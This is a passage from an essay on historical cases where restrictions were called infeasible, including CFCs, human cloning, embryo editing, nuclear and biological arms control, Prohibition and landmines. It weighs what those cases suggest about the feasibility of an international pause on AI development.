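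The industry was also small, with fewer than half a dozen major producers in the world, which made agreement and enforcement easier. Rabin noted in 1981 that the EPA could enforce a limit mainly by checking the sales records of the five American companies that made CFCs. Each buyer also bore little of the cost, because the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But the number of producers was much the same in 1980, when a ban looked infeasible, so it cannot explain what changed. It is better seen as something that let a ban succeed once governments tried. A ban might have failed if hundreds of firms in dozens of countries had made CFCs.

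### How often advance estimates of cost are wrong

Campaigners often cite CFCs as proof that industry exaggerates the cost of regulation, so it matters whether the case is typical. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost estimates for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of the actual costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three. The other 11 estimates were roughly accurate or impossible to judge. These were the regulators' own estimates, which should be less biased than the industry's.

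An earlier version of the paper (1999) breaks down the results for 25 rules. It counts an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within the estimate's stated range or within 25 percent of the estimate.

| What regulators estimated | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution or risk removed | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution or risk removed | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

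The bottom row weakens the popular lesson. Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Steel companies, for instance, spent far less than forecast on a 1976 rule about coke ovens, largely because many did not fully comply. For rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, estimates of the cost per unit were too high six times and too low six times. Overestimates outnumbered underestimates mostly because of state and foreign rules, where six of seven estimates were too high, and rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, where at least seven of eight were. Companies seem to find cheaper methods more often when they can choose their own.

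Claims that a rule is infeasible have sometimes proved wrong quickly. In 1974 a consultant told OSHA that the plastics industry could not meet a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. OSHA imposed the limit, and within a year a company was selling a process that made it much easier to meet. Complying cost the industry about a quarter of the most credible forecast. But OSHA set its 1978 limit on lead expecting new smelting methods that were still not in use 16 years later, when lead in workplace air remained above the legal level.

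Some forecasts of the cost of replacing CFCs were too high and others too low. RAND updated its cost figures for the EPA in Camm, Quinn and colleagues' *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (1986). Hammitt's *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000) compared forecasts with later prices. Forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for the two CFCs that industry used mainly for cooling and foam, and slightly too low for the one it used as a solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, when everybody was more optimistic, were too low, partly because governments sped up the phase-out before cheaper methods were ready, as Harrington and colleagues report. They class CFCs as an overestimate only because they chose the 1986 forecast, which had more influence on the American decision to sign.

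In 1980, RAND judged that technical standards were not feasible for car air conditioners. A new refrigerant, HFC-134a, overturned that judgment. No factory could produce it commercially in 1986, but from 1991 most new American cars had air conditioners that used it.

Harrington and colleagues also object to stories like this one. If protests delay a rule for several years, companies have time to find cheaper ways to comply, and the original estimate looks too high even though it might have been right if the rule had taken effect at once. This is a fair defence of many early estimates, but it applies less well to CFCs, because there was little progress from 1980 to 1986, when nobody expected regulation, and a great deal in the next five years.

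Other researchers disagree about the general pattern. Ackerman reviews a claim by the US Office of Management and Budget that regulators more often underestimate costs. Such studies also depend on which rules researchers have re-examined, and economists like to study tradable permits. The record supports some scepticism about high estimates, especially for flexible rules, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular restriction will be cheap.

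### What carries over to AI

Campaigners for AI restraint admire the ozone agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* celebrates several of the people behind it, including Andersen, who co-chaired the technical panel. The most useful parallel is with claims that nobody could verify an AI agreement. Engineers have designs and prototypes for network taps and chip monitoring but no buyer, which is roughly where HFC-134a stood in 1980. An expert who says that inspectors couldn't check a data centre today may be right, but the answer might be different five years after governments commit to a limit.

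Parson's account also suggests that engineers' answers about feasibility depend on when they are asked. If the US government asked engineers at AI companies now whether a pause is workable, the engineers could expect their answer to affect whether one happened, and a vague or discouraging reply would be safest for their employers. They would have more reason to solve the problem if a limit were already law and their companies had to prove they were obeying it. A weak first agreement could therefore be worth having. Montreal's 50 percent cut was too small to protect the ozone layer, but it gave companies a reason to find out that they could do without CFCs.

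The number of key suppliers is similar too, so the sales records of AI chip companies could be used as Rabin envisioned using those of CFC producers. But CFCs are easier to police in one respect, because they leave a trace that training runs don't. They escape into the air, where instruments like Lovelock's can detect them far from the factory, so large-scale production is hard to hide for long.

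The most important economic difference between CFCs and AI is that CFCs had substitutes. People wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and didn't care which chemical provided them. Some uses of AI are similar. For example, a hospital that wants help reading scans may be satisfied with a narrow system, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. But a company that wants a machine able to outperform people at everything has no safer product to switch to. DuPont could support a ban because it expected to sell the replacement at a higher price. AI companies might gain from a limit that kept out new competitors, but it is hard to see what they could sell in place of the systems they had agreed not to build.

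AI also leaves governments less time to act. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and six of them were largely wasted. Governments could recover from that delay because ozone loss built up over decades, but they might not be able to recover from a similar delay with superintelligence.

CFCs also gave no military advantage. American producers lost sales when their government acted alone, and DuPont wanted a treaty partly to stop that from happening again. A country that kept making CFCs while others stopped would have gained some exports, but its people would have been exposed to the same extra ultraviolet light as everyone else. One country's cheating would have made the problem somewhat worse without ruining the agreement. In the game between two AI powers, by contrast, the pessimists' case rests entirely on the claim that a government that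 races alone could gain a decisive advantage over the others. The success of the Montreal Protocol is good evidence against experts who say that a restriction is technically out of reach. It is much weaker evidence that rivals would comply with one, because nobody in 1987 feared that another country would gain decisive power by secretly making CFCs.

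## Human cloning and the claim that it could not be prevented

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, and within days commentators were saying that nobody could stop the cloning of people. Almost thirty years later, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned human. The claim that somebody would use the technique whatever the law said is closer to what people now say about AI than the CFC industry's claim that it could not manage without a product.

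### From impossible to inevitable

Ian Wilmut's team at Roslin took a cell from a ewe's udder, starved it of nutrients until its DNA became inactive, and fused it with another sheep's egg after removing the egg's DNA. The embryo grew in a surrogate ewe and became Dolly, a genetic copy of the ewe that supplied the udder cell. Seachrist (1997) reported that it took nearly 300 eggs to produce Dolly. Biologists had been trying to clone animals since the early 1950s, and had failed so often that most thought adult DNA could no longer direct the growth of a whole animal.

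Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, had to think again quickly. According to the Roanoke Times' *Science Closes In on Human Cloning* (1997), the first chapter of Silver's forthcoming book had called such cloning impossible, and the news came just in time to change it. "It basically means that there are no limits," Silver said. The publisher's description of the book, *Remaking Eden*, which BookWire reproduces, called the cloning of a human being "in all probability, inevitable". Silver's own text made a wider claim about "reprogenetic" technologies, which combine reproductive medicine with genetics. CGS, in *The Threshold Challenge of the New Human Genetic Technologies*, quotes Silver as writing that their use "is inevitable" and that "whether we like it or not, the global marketplace will reign supreme". (CGS, the Center for Genetics and Society, campaigned for a worldwide ban on human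 cloning.)

Silver's confidence came largely from the history of in vitro fertilisation. Silver recalled in Reason's *Liberation Biology* that when the first test-tube baby was born, nearly everyone said they would never use the technique, even if they were infertile. Then a few couples used it, others saw their babies, and the objections faded. Silver expected the same to happen with cloning and genetic enhancement and opposed new federal laws, but agreed that it would be unethical to make a child with an unproven method. Silver also said in The Independent that letting parents buy genetic advantages would logically lead to "a society that is torn apart", and added, "I don't have a solution though."

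Others doubted that laws would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Report Cloning Adult Mammal* reported that experts agreed "the genie is irretrievably out of the bottle". Wilmut wanted laws against cloning people, but the ethicist Ronald Munson said the technology was "not, in principle, policeable". Others said that scientists facing bans on IVF had moved to Singapore and elsewhere. "Cloning Can't Be Stopped", an essay in MIT Technology Review, argued that people would accept cloning if it became safe, as they had accepted IVF. An essay in The New Republic (2001) described this fatalism, "If it can be done, it will be done", as an American habit of mind.

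Some early forecasts were better. Colin Stewart of the National Cancer Institute told Seachrist that human embryos start to use their own genes earlier than sheep embryos, and that this alone might prevent human cloning. Munson thought a rich eccentric might well try it, but expected public distaste to keep it rare.

The people who promised to clone a human were not very convincing. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced a plan to clone children for infertile couples. An Associated Press report that Choate (1998) reposted that September said Seed had no medical degree, money or institution behind him. By then he was planning to clone himself and promising a pregnancy within two and a half years. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted in Time, gave Seed "as much chance of cloning a human as my Uncle Morty does". In December 2002 Clonaid, a company with ties to a religion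 that sees cloning as a first step to immortality, said that a cloned baby called Eve had been born. It never let independent scientists test the child's DNA.

The claim that nobody could stop cloning was to some extent self-defeating, because these announcements mostly helped opponents of cloning. Times Higher Education's *Seed plants an idea* (1998) reports that within a week of Seed's announcement, President Clinton, the US Congress and the French president were all calling for a ban. CGS says that Clonaid's claim led several governments to speed up their own bans.

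### Fukuyama on defeatism

The best-known reply is Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on President George W. Bush's bioethics council, gave three chapters to the politics of controlling biotechnology, according to a review in The Christian Century. Fukuyama's magazine essay *Gene Regime* (2002) makes the case more briefly, and calls the belief that nobody can control technology one of the greatest obstacles to thinking about regulation. Enthusiasts and investors assert this belief "gleefully", Fukuyama wrote, while many people who would like to slow technology down have given in to "defeatism". Fukuyama thought the pessimists were wrong, but warned that their view could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy if adopted by too many people".

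The essay lists things that governments already control as evidence, including nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, chemical agents and drugs that act on the brain. Its best example is medical research on people. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed 399 black men with syphilis for 40 years without telling them what they had, and in many cases without treating them when medicines became available. After this and other scandals became public, the US government introduced rules in 1974 that researchers must still follow. Fukuyama thought American rules on human experiments were the strongest anywhere, even though Americans supposedly dislike regulation more than anyone. In a talk about the book, he added the case of South Korea, where parents had used prenatal tests to avoid having girls. In the early 1990s, 122 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government then began to enforce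 its existing laws, and the ratio moved back towards even.

An audience member objected that an American ban would not stop an Italian laboratory. Fukuyama conceded that the science would probably move abroad without an international agreement. German drug companies had moved laboratories to Britain and the United States to escape strict rules on genetic research. But a country could still decide what its own clinics did. A law against incest keeps its purpose even if a couple can marry elsewhere, and nobody proposes repealing the law against murder because murders still happen.

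The comparison with murder works for cloning because each breach does limited harm, and a cloned child born abroad would not force any other country to start cloning. It is a poor answer to people who call an AI pause impossible, since many of them fear that a single breach would give the cheater permanent control. Fukuyama also gave no example of a government that had failed to regulate something because it believed regulation was hopeless. He mentioned the self-fulfilling prophecy only in parentheses, and the rest of the essay argues only that the pessimists are mistaken.

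### What governments agreed to forbid

Cloning laws distinguish between two uses of a cloned embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the embryo in a woman's womb so that it can become a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days and take stem cells from it, which they hope to turn into replacement tissue. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed bitterly about research cloning. That disagreement limited the law more than any doubt about enforcement did.

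The US government's first response was to restrict funding. Federal money already could not be used for research that created human embryos, and in March 1997 Clinton barred its use for any cloning of a human being and asked private scientists to refrain voluntarily. The biotechnology industry's trade association had already endorsed a voluntary ban, modelled on the pause geneticists observed in the 1970s while they assessed the risks of recombinant DNA.

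In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol against "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". It binds only the countries that ratify it. By March 2003, according to CGS, 29 of the Council's members had signed it and 13 had ratified it. Britain stayed out because it found the parent convention too strict on embryo research, and Germany because it found it too lax. Both had their own laws, but in November 2001 a court ruled that Britain's 1990 act on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. About 34 countries had banned reproductive cloning by March 2003, up from 24 in November 2001, but they held a minority of the world's population.

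A worldwide treaty seemed achievable in August 2001, when France and Germany asked the United Nations to draft one against reproductive cloning alone. The United States and many Catholic countries wanted it to cover research cloning too, but countries with stem cell programmes, such as Britain, refused. In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

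Congress deadlocked in the same way. The House of Representatives passed a bill against both kinds of cloning in 2001, but in the Senate neither that bill nor a rival one had enough votes. Fukuyama preferred the broader ban but said British-style licensing would be an acceptable compromise. No federal law against human cloning has passed since. Some states have banned it, starting with California and Michigan, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it has authority over any attempt. But the agency can consider only whether a procedure is safe and effective, so it could no longer object if cloning became safe. Campaigners who insisted on a broad ban helped to prevent a narrow one that nearly everybody supported, which is the opposite of what the popular version of the Overton window predicts.

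### Why nobody has cloned a person

For at least the first fifteen years, the technical difficulty would probably have been enough to prevent human cloning. Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Lee Silver on cloning, biotechnology* (2001) notes that cloned animals suffered birth defects, some of which appeared only later in life. Travis's *Dolly Was Lucky* reported scientists' warnings that cloning was too dangerous for people. Stewart was right that primates would be harder to clone than sheep. Scientists in Oregon were the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos, and only in 2013, after a celebrated South Korean claim to have done so proved fraudulent.

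In January 2018, scientists at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two macaques called Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The team made them from the cells of an aborted monkey fetus, placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get six pregnancies and two healthy babies. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, 181 embryos in 42 surrogates led to 22 pregnancies and two live births, but both babies soon died. Muming Poo, who helped lead the work, said that in principle a technical barrier to cloning humans had fallen, but that the team had no intention of doing it.

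Cloning a living adult would require adult cells, which produced no lasting success in 42 attempts in the monkey experiment. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent per surrogate. Even at that rate, a doctor would need on average about fifteen women for each child who lived, and seven or eight of them would become pregnant. The other pregnancies would end in miscarriage, stillbirth or the death of a newborn. No hospital could defend that, even if no law mentioned cloning.

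Better technique might bring the losses down. In 2024 scientists from the same Shanghai institute described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, after they gave the embryo a placenta from an ordinary embryo. Companies have also had years of practice cloning dogs, cats and horses for paying customers, but no one has been able to practise on people. Silver and the essay in MIT Technology Review predicted that people would accept cloning once it was safe, but doctors could make it safe only through a long series of trials on women and children that medical ethics rules forbid. Restraint therefore keeps the technique dangerous, which keeps people in favour of restraint. Campaigners for an AI pause complain about a similar loop that works against restraint.

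It is harder to say how much of this restraint came from cloning laws. The laws were probably not essential, since the United States has many fertility clinics and no federal ban, and nobody has shown that a clone was born there either. Professional norms seem to have mattered more. Roslin's scientists opposed human cloning before most countries had a law about it, and a doctor who tried it would risk losing their medical licence, their job and any chance of publishing. People who didn't face these pressures, like Seed, also lacked the skill and money to succeed.

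Few people wanted a clone badly enough to change this, and most of those who might have needed cloning found a substitute, as the makers of refrigerators did. Silver's example of a patient who might need cloning was a man who produced no mature sperm, and fertility doctors were already learning to help most infertile men by injecting a single sperm into an egg. Research cloning lost much of its appeal after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan showed how to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

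It is also possible that a cloned child exists and nobody has said so. As Silver pointed out, neighbours would see only a boy who looked a lot like his father. But most people who have said they were trying to clone a child wanted publicity, and a secret success would have needed a skilled team and many surrogates, all of whom kept quiet.

### The edited babies in China

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, is a harder test of restraint than cloning because it is technically easier and more parents might want it. Silver told Reason in the late 1990s that graduate students learned to add genes to mouse embryos in their first year. CRISPR, an editing tool that scientists developed from 2012, made precise changes much cheaper.

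In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Because their father had HIV, the edits were meant to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had reliable ways to stop a father from infecting his children, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for very little benefit. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people. An application to a hospital ethics committee reportedly compared the project with IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. If so, Silver's story, in which a shocking first birth leads to acceptance, may have encouraged the experiment.

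Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's work, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's 2003 guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. His breach of them led China to make implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, punishable since 2021 by up to seven years in prison.

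In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries, including two of the pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. They suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself, provided that it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. Governments never adopted the plan together, but many already prohibited such pregnancies. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies forbade them, five with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them. In the United States, Congress has used its annual budget laws since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering any trial of the procedure.

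Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, counts three gene-edited children, the twins and a girl born in 2019, all in China. That is more than the known number of human clones but far fewer than one would expect from a technique that so many laboratories can use. Fukuyama, whom Walker interviewed about 25 years after the book, was still less hopeful than in 2002. He thought the barriers to such experiments were "still fairly high" but said they were going to happen because they were such an obvious path for somebody with money and ambition.

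Such people have appeared. In 2025 the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates, the move abroad that Munson's contemporaries predicted in 1997. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company testing ways to repair disease-causing genes. Its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. These companies are more serious opponents of restraint than Seed was, because they have money and scientists and say they want to establish safety before anyone becomes pregnant. In May 2025 three professional and industry groups for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

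### What the absence of clones can prove

The absence of human clones could have three explanations. Cloning may have been unstoppable, and we have been lucky so far. Laws and norms may have held it back. Or it may have been so hard, and so few people may have wanted it, that it would not have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1997 thought all three equally likely, and that the chance of seeing no clone by now was 10 percent if cloning was unstoppable and 80 percent under each of the other explanations. That person should now put about 6 percent on the first explanation and 47 percent on each of the others. The absence of clones is strong evidence against the claim that cloning was bound to happen soon, but it does not help to choose between the other two explanations.

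The absence of a human clone is weaker evidence against claims without a date. Seed's promise of a pregnancy by early 2001 failed, but Silver said only that people would accept a group of technologies, including cloning and embryo selection, "in the long term". The absence of a clone so far cannot refute that. Critics who quote "inevitable" as a failed prediction about cloning are quoting a sentence about the whole group, some of which did spread, such as embryo selection, which fertility clinics now sell routinely.

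The case also shows little about how calling something infeasible can make it so. That first requires the people who matter to believe the claim, and here they didn't. Governments heard for years that a ban would be useless and passed bans anyway. Such claims therefore don't always discourage action, at least when voters and companies lose almost nothing from the restriction. The case can't show what would have happened if ministers had believed Munson. It is also only one case, and campaigners like to cite it because it ended the way they wanted.

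Countries and companies would give up much more by restraining AI. A country that cloned people would have gained no advantage over its rivals, and no large company had built its business on human cloning. Biotechnology firms lost nothing by condemning it, and their trade association did so within days. Breaches of a cloning ban are also easier to confirm, since a DNA test can show whether a child is a clone, whereas a hidden training run leaves no such evidence. The ban on editing embryos may soon be a closer comparison with AI, because the ban has well-funded opponents and embryo editing has potential customers. If one of the new companies shows that its method is safe, governments will have to decide whether to keep forbidding something that parents can go abroad to buy.

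## When claims of infeasibility are right, and how to tell

Experts said industry could not manage without CFCs, and commentators expected human clones within a few years. Both were wrong. Such cases show that claims of infeasibility can be mistaken, but not that they usually are, because people pick the cases after seeing how they turned out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts have called 400 restrictions infeasible since 1900. If they were wrong one time in ten, a campaigner has 40 mistakes to choose from, and if they were wrong half the time, 200. An article listing five of them would look the same either way. Someone who thinks restraint is hopeless can just as easily list restrictions that failed, such as Prohibition.

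Restrictions that nobody attempted make counting harder still. If an infeasibility claim prevented the attempt, the restriction is on neither list. Governments also tend to try what looks achievable, so the restrictions they tried probably succeeded more often than the untried ones would have.

### Looking for a broader count

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, and then chooses "a promising potential example" to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out technologies that everybody rushed to adopt.

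*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the project's first three case studies. Reflecting sunlight by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times more expensive to build. Drug companies could have tested Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

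Korzekwa thinks much of the restraint came from social norms. A chief executive who broke the safety rules to build a reactor would be ruined even if the reactor ran perfectly. But norms within a small research community can change fast. After Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a 2006 paper on reflecting sunlight, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

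Korzekwa's main doubt is that AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create than companies or countries would have in these cases. The benefits of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to nearly everyone, so no single company or country gave up anything close to the full amount. The cases also involve dangers that grow with the number of plants or trials, so restraint that works most of the time prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint as effective as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

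By 2022, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, had gathered a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas's essay on the project, includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. In one case, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

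Maas argues that such lists understate how common restraint is, because few people remember weapons that nobody built, and those who do tend to assume the weapons would never have worked. That is a fair point, but some of those weapons would not have worked, or not well enough to be worth the money. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars and drivers' wish to go touring, but poor batteries probably mattered more.

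The essay's most useful figure is on nuclear weapons, because it includes failures as well as successes. Maas estimates that countries began or considered 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. If each programme belonged to a different country, 68 to 74 percent of them stopped short of a weapon. But those countries gave up individually while others kept their bombs. An AI pause would need the leaders to stop, and the United States and the Soviet Union never gave up their nuclear weapons.

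Some people who call AI unstoppable rely on a general view that technologies arrive when their time comes. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, finds evidence on both sides. Inventors have explored only a little of what is possible, and a technology that gets ahead by luck can stay ahead, so a technology that people pass over may stay undeveloped. But useful inventions may be few, and many routes lead to the same regularities in nature. AI seems closer to this second, more pessimistic account, since many laboratories already know the basic recipe, though they would still have to pay for a data centre.

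### Four restrictions that failed

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The plan built on a report by a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting uranium, so the authority should run the mines and plants itself. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

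Anyone who said in 1946 that Stalin would never accept the plan was almost certainly right. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the plan required him to stop it while his main rival kept the only bombs in the world. In the game between the two governments, his payoff from holding back was very low until the Americans disarmed, and no reassuring speech could have changed that. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an argument that nuclear weapons should be easier to control than AI. Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and extra bombs add little once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas more capable AI may always be worth having. So diplomats failed at what was probably the easier problem, though in 1968 they agreed on a more modest treaty against the spread of nuclear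 weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 got much further, banning an entire class of weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositary governments, yet it then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

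Soviet beliefs about the United States may have contributed. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. But inspection would have been difficult even between governments that trusted each other, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest to reach when civilian and military uses of a technology look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy. Both conditions apply to AI, so inspectors would have to see a great deal to catch a cheat, and whatever they saw might give away secrets.

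The United States prohibited making and selling alcohol from January 1920. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level and then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. The law therefore reduced drinking, but it also enriched gangsters, corrupted the police and lost public support. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the Eighteenth Amendment, claimed that repealing it was infeasible, saying that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed the repeal in December 1933.

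In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and had laid mines across much of Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. The other members, around 160 countries, stayed. A sceptic who said in 1997 that the ban would not survive a serious military threat was right about the countries that later faced one, but not about most members.

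All these restrictions except Prohibition failed because a rival refused the terms, cheated or never joined, so they resemble an AI pause more closely than the restrictions on CFCs or cloning do. They also show that a restriction can partly fail and still be worth having. The Soviet programme was a terrible breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but most members seem to have complied.

### Kennedy's forecast

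In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By the end of 1975 there were six, including Israel, which has never confirmed having the bomb. India, which is not included in the six, had exploded one device. Today there are nine nuclear powers.

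The forecast may have been self-defeating. Kennedy had said that it would come true "unless we are successful", and governments then worked hard at prevention. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, some American officials wondered whether the United States should let friendly countries such as India and Japan arm themselves. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, which advised in January 1965 that the United States should try much harder to prevent the spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work.

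Kennedy may also have been too pessimistic. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one badly enough. Sweden, for example, gave up its plans in the 1960s partly because of the cost and opposition at home. Moeed Yusuf, who reviewed decades of proliferation forecasts for the Brookings Institution in 2009, found that most had overestimated the pace. If there would have been ten nuclear powers without any new effort, the warning and the work that followed prevented one rather than sixteen.

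An overly pessimistic warning does less damage than an overly pessimistic claim of infeasibility. If Kennedy's warning was too pessimistic, it led governments to do more than they needed to. If Johnson had believed that the spread of nuclear weapons was unstoppable and had helped India and Japan get the bomb, he would have had no way to discover his mistake.

### The case for saying it

An expert who believes an AI pause cannot work still has good reasons to say so. Hiding this belief to avoid discouraging people would be deceptive, and listeners who found out would trust the expert less on other subjects, including the dangers of AI. But an expert who thinks a pause has a 5 percent chance of working should say so rather than call it impossible.

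The claim can also redirect effort to something more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners could raise the chance of a pause by 1 percentage point, and that a pause would raise humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence by 40 points. Their campaign would then raise the chance of survival by 0.4 points. If they could raise it by 1 point through technical safety work instead, persuading them to switch does good. But if they could raise the chance of a pause by 5 points, campaigning would add 2 points to the chance of survival, and the same advice does harm. The comparison depends on how much the campaign changes the chance of a pause, not on how likely a pause is overall. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) makes the same point about dismissing restraint because it will never work, and calls many of these dismissals too quick. Carlsmith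 works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

Carlsmith takes the obstacles more seriously than most supporters of restraint do. One is that algorithms keep improving. By an estimate that Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a secret project has a share s of the leader's computing power, and the leader stops, the project catches up after

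months = 8 × log₂(1/s)

With a tenth of the leader's computing power it would take about 27 months, and with a hundredth about 53. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first figure could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI that automates research could have the opposite effect. The conclusion is that a large coalition could probably be confident of a pause lasting a few years, but perhaps not decades. So whether a pause is infeasible may depend on how long a pause the speaker has in mind.

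Another obstacle arises when someone wants to resume development after a pause. A national regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets from competitors, as aviation regulators do. No neutral body could do this for the United States and China, since each would expect inspectors to pass its methods to the other. Carlsmith also worries that enforcing a pause would concentrate power in one country or coalition, and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. These two worries are reasons to think some kinds of pause undesirable, not infeasible.

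In an online debate in September 2023, critics listed similar harms and argued that a pause would backfire. Safety researchers would be stuck testing ideas on models no better than GPT-4. Less careful developers would move abroad or go underground. Chips would keep improving, so AI would leap forward when the pause was lifted. If chip performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, hardware would be 16 times better after a ten-year pause. No government has paused, so these predictions are untested. But the point about chips was a good objection to the proposals of the time, which mostly limited training and ignored hardware, and it identified a gap that treaty designers needed to fix. The treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026 also control chips.

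The risk of handing the lead to the least careful developers is harder to fix. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) objects to people who want careful companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, but have no plan for what happens if others race on. Alexander supports a global pause but wants a fallback in which careful companies stay ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last moment, which they can't do if they stop alone now. Alexander also recalls that until about 2023 people worried about AI thought a global pause had only a slim chance, and that they were right to raise their estimate after ChatGPT alerted the public. By this account, these specialists had been too pessimistic about what was politically possible.

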